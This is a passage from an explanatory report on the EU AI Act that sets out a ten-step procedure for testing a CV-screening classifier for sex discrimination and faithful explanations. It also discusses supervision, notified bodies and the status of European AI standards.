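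Most private employers are therefore exempt, but the care-home employer may not be. The Act's recitals include social services among the areas in which private entities provide public services, and Article 27 does not expressly require the AI system itself to deliver the service. An employer outside Article 27 will probably still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Article 26 requires it to use the provider's instructions for that assessment. The employer can record the evidence on both duties in the same assessment.

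### Ten steps in one order

The following procedure combines the legal duties with the research on testing. It is not itself law, and an assessor can adapt it.

1. **Fix the purpose and the groups.** Write down what the system helps to decide, who loses if it is wrong, which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable.
2. **Measure disparities** in the decisions, with margins of error, and run a substitution test.
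3. **Test the explanations** by deleting or changing the words they name, and compare the effect with that of random words.
4. **Compare explanation quality by group**, using people whose scores are about equally far from the threshold.
5. **Trace disparities to words.** Find the words that most often count against the worse-treated group, change them in every text and count the decisions that change.
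6. **Ask whether those words are justified** by the needs of the job, the law or the patient's condition.
7. **Repair** the labels, the data or the model.
8. **Repeat every test** on texts that played no part in the repair.
9. **Record** the results, including the failures.
10. **Monitor** the system in use.

The assessor tests the explanations before tracing because an unfaithful explanation would lead the assessor to the wrong word. Tracing has to end in a count because each explanation covers only one CV. Step 8 repeats all the tests, including those the system passed the first time, because experiments with penalties on particular words have shown that a model can become fairer on one measure and worse on another.

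Step 6 needs the employer as well as the software company, because the employer knows the job and would have to defend the rule in court.

### The care-manager classifier from start to finish

Suppose the software company sets three limits before testing. The true positive rates for women and men may not differ by more than 5 percentage points. At least 80% of the explanations in each group must pass a deletion test, and the two pass rates may not differ by more than 5 points. EU law contains none of these numbers, so the company has to justify them.

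The first test of the decisions fails, because the true positive rates differ by 15 points.

To test the explanations, the company takes 500 rejected CVs from women and 500 from men, all with scores between 0.40 and 0.49 and a similar spread for each sex. If one group's scores were further below the threshold, its explanations would seem worse, because deleting a few words would rarely lift those CVs over it. This test doesn't require anyone to judge which applicants were qualified, so the company can also use CVs from outside its test set of 2,000.

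The company deletes the ten words that, according to its explanation tool, weighed most against each applicant. This reverses 83% of the women's rejections and 84% of the men's, while deleting ten random words reverses about 5%. The explanations pass this test, so the company can use them to look for the cause of the gap.

"Part-time" is the word that most often counts against the rejected women. Among the 400 qualified people of each sex, 150 women and 40 men mention it. When the company replaces it with "full-time", the classifier recommends another 38 of the women and 10 of the men. The penalty therefore affects about a quarter of each sex's applicants who mention part-time work, but almost four times as many women as men mention it. Without the penalty, the classifier would recommend 74.5% of the qualified women and 82.5% of the qualified men, so the word accounts for about half of the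 15-point gap.

The employer might say that part-timers have gained less experience. Choosing experienced managers is a legitimate aim, but the trained readers, applying a written rule, had already judged these 150 women qualified. The employer could also ask for total hours of relevant work, which would measure experience more directly and harm fewer women. The penalty would probably fail the test in *Bilka*, which also concerned part-timers.

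The company retrains the classifier on labels from the trained readers and penalises it for relying on "part-time" and "career break", then repeats the tests on new CVs, with the same number of people in each group. Lowering the threshold for women would be the quickest repair, but it would also treat men less favourably because of their sex, which EU law allows only within narrow rules on positive action.

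| Test | Women | Men | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people recommended, before | 260 of 400 (65%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 15 points | 9 to 21 |
| Qualified people recommended, after | 300 of 400 (75%) | 316 of 400 (79%) | 4 points | −2 to 10 |
| Rejections reversed by deleting ten words, before | 415 of 500 (83%) | 420 of 500 (84%) | 1 point | −4 to 6 |
| Rejections reversed by deleting ten words, after | 310 of 500 (62%) | 355 of 500 (71%) | 9 points | 3 to 15 |

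The decisions have improved a lot, and the measured gap of 4 points is within the company's limit. However, the interval includes both zero and 10, so the test does not prove that the classifier treats women and men equally. With a measured gap of 4 points, the company would need roughly 13,600 qualified people of each sex to bring the whole interval below 5 points. If a further repair reduced the measured gap to 1 point, about 850 of each would be enough, so the company should spend its money on that repair rather than on a larger test.

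The explanations now fail both limits, because fewer than 80% pass for either sex and the 9-point gap is too large to put down to chance. The classifier has improved on one duty but still fails the joint check. A company that had repeated only the decision test would have reported a success.

To find out what the explanations are missing, the company takes the 190 women and 145 men whose rejections stood after the deletion and changes the dates in their CVs so that there are no missing years between jobs. This reverses another 80 of the women's rejections and 25 of the men's. The classifier has stopped penalising the words for a career break and started penalising the missing years. The tool cannot show this because it ranks only single words. If it could name missing years as a reason, the shares would be 78% for women and 76% for men, nearly equal and just short of the limit.

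The failed explanation test has therefore uncovered a bias that may account for some of the remaining 4-point gap. The company has to return to step 5 and treat missing years as it treated "part-time". The company cannot honestly declare that the classifier meets the requirements until it passes.

### What to do with each result

| Decisions | Explanations | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Release the system, publish the margins of error and monitor it |
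| Pass | Fail | Hold the release, keep the explanations away from applicants and recruiters, and look for causes that the tool cannot name |
| Fail | Pass | Use the explanations to find the words behind the gap, then justify the rule in writing or repair it |
| Fail | Fail | Do not release the system. Fix the explanations first or build a simpler model, because otherwise nobody knows what to repair |

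The repaired classifier is in the second row. Its decisions look fair, but its false reasons mislead the women who receive them about their cases and may conceal a new proxy. A company under pressure to sell will be tempted to release such a system anyway, because a poor explanation seems a lesser fault than an unfair decision.

In the third row, the employer may prefer vaguer explanations because the truthful ones give rejected applicants evidence against it. Vaguer explanations would make the system fail the explanation duty as well.

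After the classifier is released, an employer with reason to believe that it presents a risk to fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. The provider must report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

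The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for the system's automatic logs is six months. A discrimination case can easily last longer than six months. The employer should keep each score, explanation and recruiter's decision for as long as an applicant could sue, within the limits of data protection law. If the company supplies explanation cards of the kind Günther and colleagues propose, each card could also state how often explanations of that type pass the deletion test for women and for men.

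For monitoring, the provider must have a plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. A useful plan for the CV classifier would track the following figures by sex and age, separately for each large customer:

- the share of applicants recommended
- how often recruiters overrule the classifier
- the share of explanations that fail on a fresh sample

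A later repair can bring back the first step as well, because a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

### Changes for a court tool and a triage tool

For a tool that helps judges interpret facts and law, the assessor uses step 2 to compare the quality of the help instead of selection rates. Lawyers who have not seen the output can list the relevant provisions and facts in a sample of cases, and the assessor can then measure how many of these the tool finds for each language, region and type of party. In step 3, the assessor also checks that each cited judgment exists and supports the point it is cited for.

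Justification also works differently in court. An employer can cite a business need, but a fact should influence a court tool only if it matters under the applicable law. If the tool gives worse help in a minority language and the provider cannot fix this, the court can stop using it for cases in that language. A court is a public body, so it needs an Article 27 assessment and must register its use of the tool. The judgment will usually contain the main elements of the decision, so Article 86 mostly adds an explanation of the tool's role.

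For emergency triage, step 2 compares the share of urgent patients the system misses in each group. Doctors should judge the urgency of the sampled cases without seeing the system's ranking. The comparison by ethnic origin will often have to rely on Article 4a. A nurse has only seconds to read an explanation, so the test should measure whether nurses who see it catch more of the system's mistakes, and whether they do so equally well for every group.

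There are medical reasons to use some words that correlate with a protected group. An 85-year-old with chest pain may well need to be seen before a 25-year-old, and removing age from the notes could harm older patients. Using "noncompliant" is much harder to defend, because the word describes the staff's opinion of a patient rather than the urgency of the case. Lowering the threshold for everyone is a possible fix, but it puts more patients in the urgent queue and can delay those who need help most. Monitoring can use later diagnoses to find patients the system ranked too low.

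### Who checks the work

The provider of the CV classifier does its own conformity assessment, because Article 43 prescribes internal control for every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring, emergency triage, policing and justice. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it. No outside body has to see the test results before the sale, even while the technical standards are missing. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these uses if it finds that internal control does not work well enough.

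Many medical devices need an outside check by a **notified body**, a testing organisation that a member state has designated. Under the amended Article 43, the provider of a triage system that is both a medical device and a listed use follows the procedure for devices. Bodies that already assess devices may also assess the AI requirements for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

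These bodies may know more about patient safety than about discrimination. The Act requires the authorities that designate them to have expertise in fundamental rights where necessary. It requires the bodies themselves to know about AI, data and the Act's requirements, but does not explicitly require them to know equality law.

National market surveillance authorities supervise the system after it is sold. They can demand all the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. They can get the source code only if they need it and other checks have failed. Anyone can complain to them, including a rejected applicant. When an authority finds a breach, it can order a correction within at most 15 working days or have the system taken off the market. For tools used by courts and police, the member state must appoint its data protection authority or one with similar independence, and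 the supervision may not interfere with judges' work.

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office replaces the national authority as supervisor when the same company or group of companies develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. It would therefore supervise a language-model developer that sold its own CV screener, but not a software company that built one on another company's model. The arrangement excludes medical devices, court tools and some other systems. Employers who only use such a screener stay under national supervision. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and can appoint outside auditors. It can also help a national authority that cannot get information about the underlying model.

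**Equality bodies** can ask the market surveillance authority under Article 77 to organise a technical test, with their close involvement, if the documentation doesn't show whether a system discriminates. This is probably the Act's best opportunity for someone other than the provider to check both duties together. The equality body could ask for the deletion test and the group comparison on the same CVs. Under a new rule, requests for documents go through the market surveillance authority, but the European Union explains that equality bodies may still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

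Under Article 82, the authority can order the provider or employer to remove a risk even when the system meets every requirement. This power matters for the joint check because no provision expressly requires explanations to be equally good for women and men. An authority that found the 9-point gap could argue that the gap puts fundamental rights at risk, even if the documentation met the requirements.

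### What the European standards cover

Companies will mostly rely on standards to work out what these duties require in practice. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements, but only those that the standard covers.

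The table combines the July position from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité website, and the German consultation dates from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Document | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved by the member countries |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation, in Germany until 11 November 2026 |
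| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | The same |

The quality management standard is the most advanced, but sources disagree about its legal effect. The European Parliament's timeline describes it as a harmonised standard published in October, whereas the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marks it as not harmonised. A provider should check the Official Journal for the reference. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the standard is meant to support a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers how a company organises its compliance, so even a listed standard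 would not show that a particular classifier is fair or that its explanations are true.

The bias standard matters more here, and its published scope is worrying. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the draft defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and models. This includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The Act addresses bias that could lead to prohibited discrimination, whether or not the company objects to it. If an employer specified that it preferred full-time careers, the penalty on part-time work might not count as unwanted. The word "includes" leaves room for a broader definition in the full text, which the final standard needs.

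The standard-setting procedure may make such gaps hard to close quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the Commission checks whether each draft is eligible for harmonisation before public consultation. Equinet, the network of equality bodies, is among the 17 organisations that Smith says can comment through JTC 21. But under the accelerated process in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive consultation result skips the final vote, and comments from the consultation are left for the next version. A serious fault that equality bodies point out could therefore remain in the first edition.

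The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if it thinks the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. Read literally, however, Article 41 allows this only while the EU has not published a reference to a standard covering the same requirements. If the Official Journal referenced a weak bias standard, companies that followed it would get the presumption of conformity and, on this reading, the Commission could not replace it with common specifications.

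None of the standards in the table has a title or published scope that covers both duties. Bias, transparency and human oversight each have a separate document. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) describes a technical report that explains how the standards fit together. That report could at least include guidance to use them on the same system, but explaining how the standards relate does not require a company to compare explanation quality between women and men.

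The dashboard that Teodorescu and colleagues propose comes closer. It would show fairness metrics for selected groups, and they recommend adding measures of explanation quality. Companies would assess themselves every year, and the dashboard would show whether an outside body had audited their scores. Measures for both duties would then appear together, but the design does not break down explanation quality by group.

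They also worry about computation, since they calculate that seven protected characteristics would require 5,040 scores. But 5,040 is the number of orders in which seven characteristics can be listed. They can be combined in 127 ways, although each combination contains several groups. The small size of some groups is a more serious limit than computation.

Until a standard covers the joint check, the care-home employer has to rely on its contract with the software company. The contract could require the company to report the true positive rate of the version the employer is buying and the share of its explanations that pass a deletion test, both broken down by sex and age, with margins of error.
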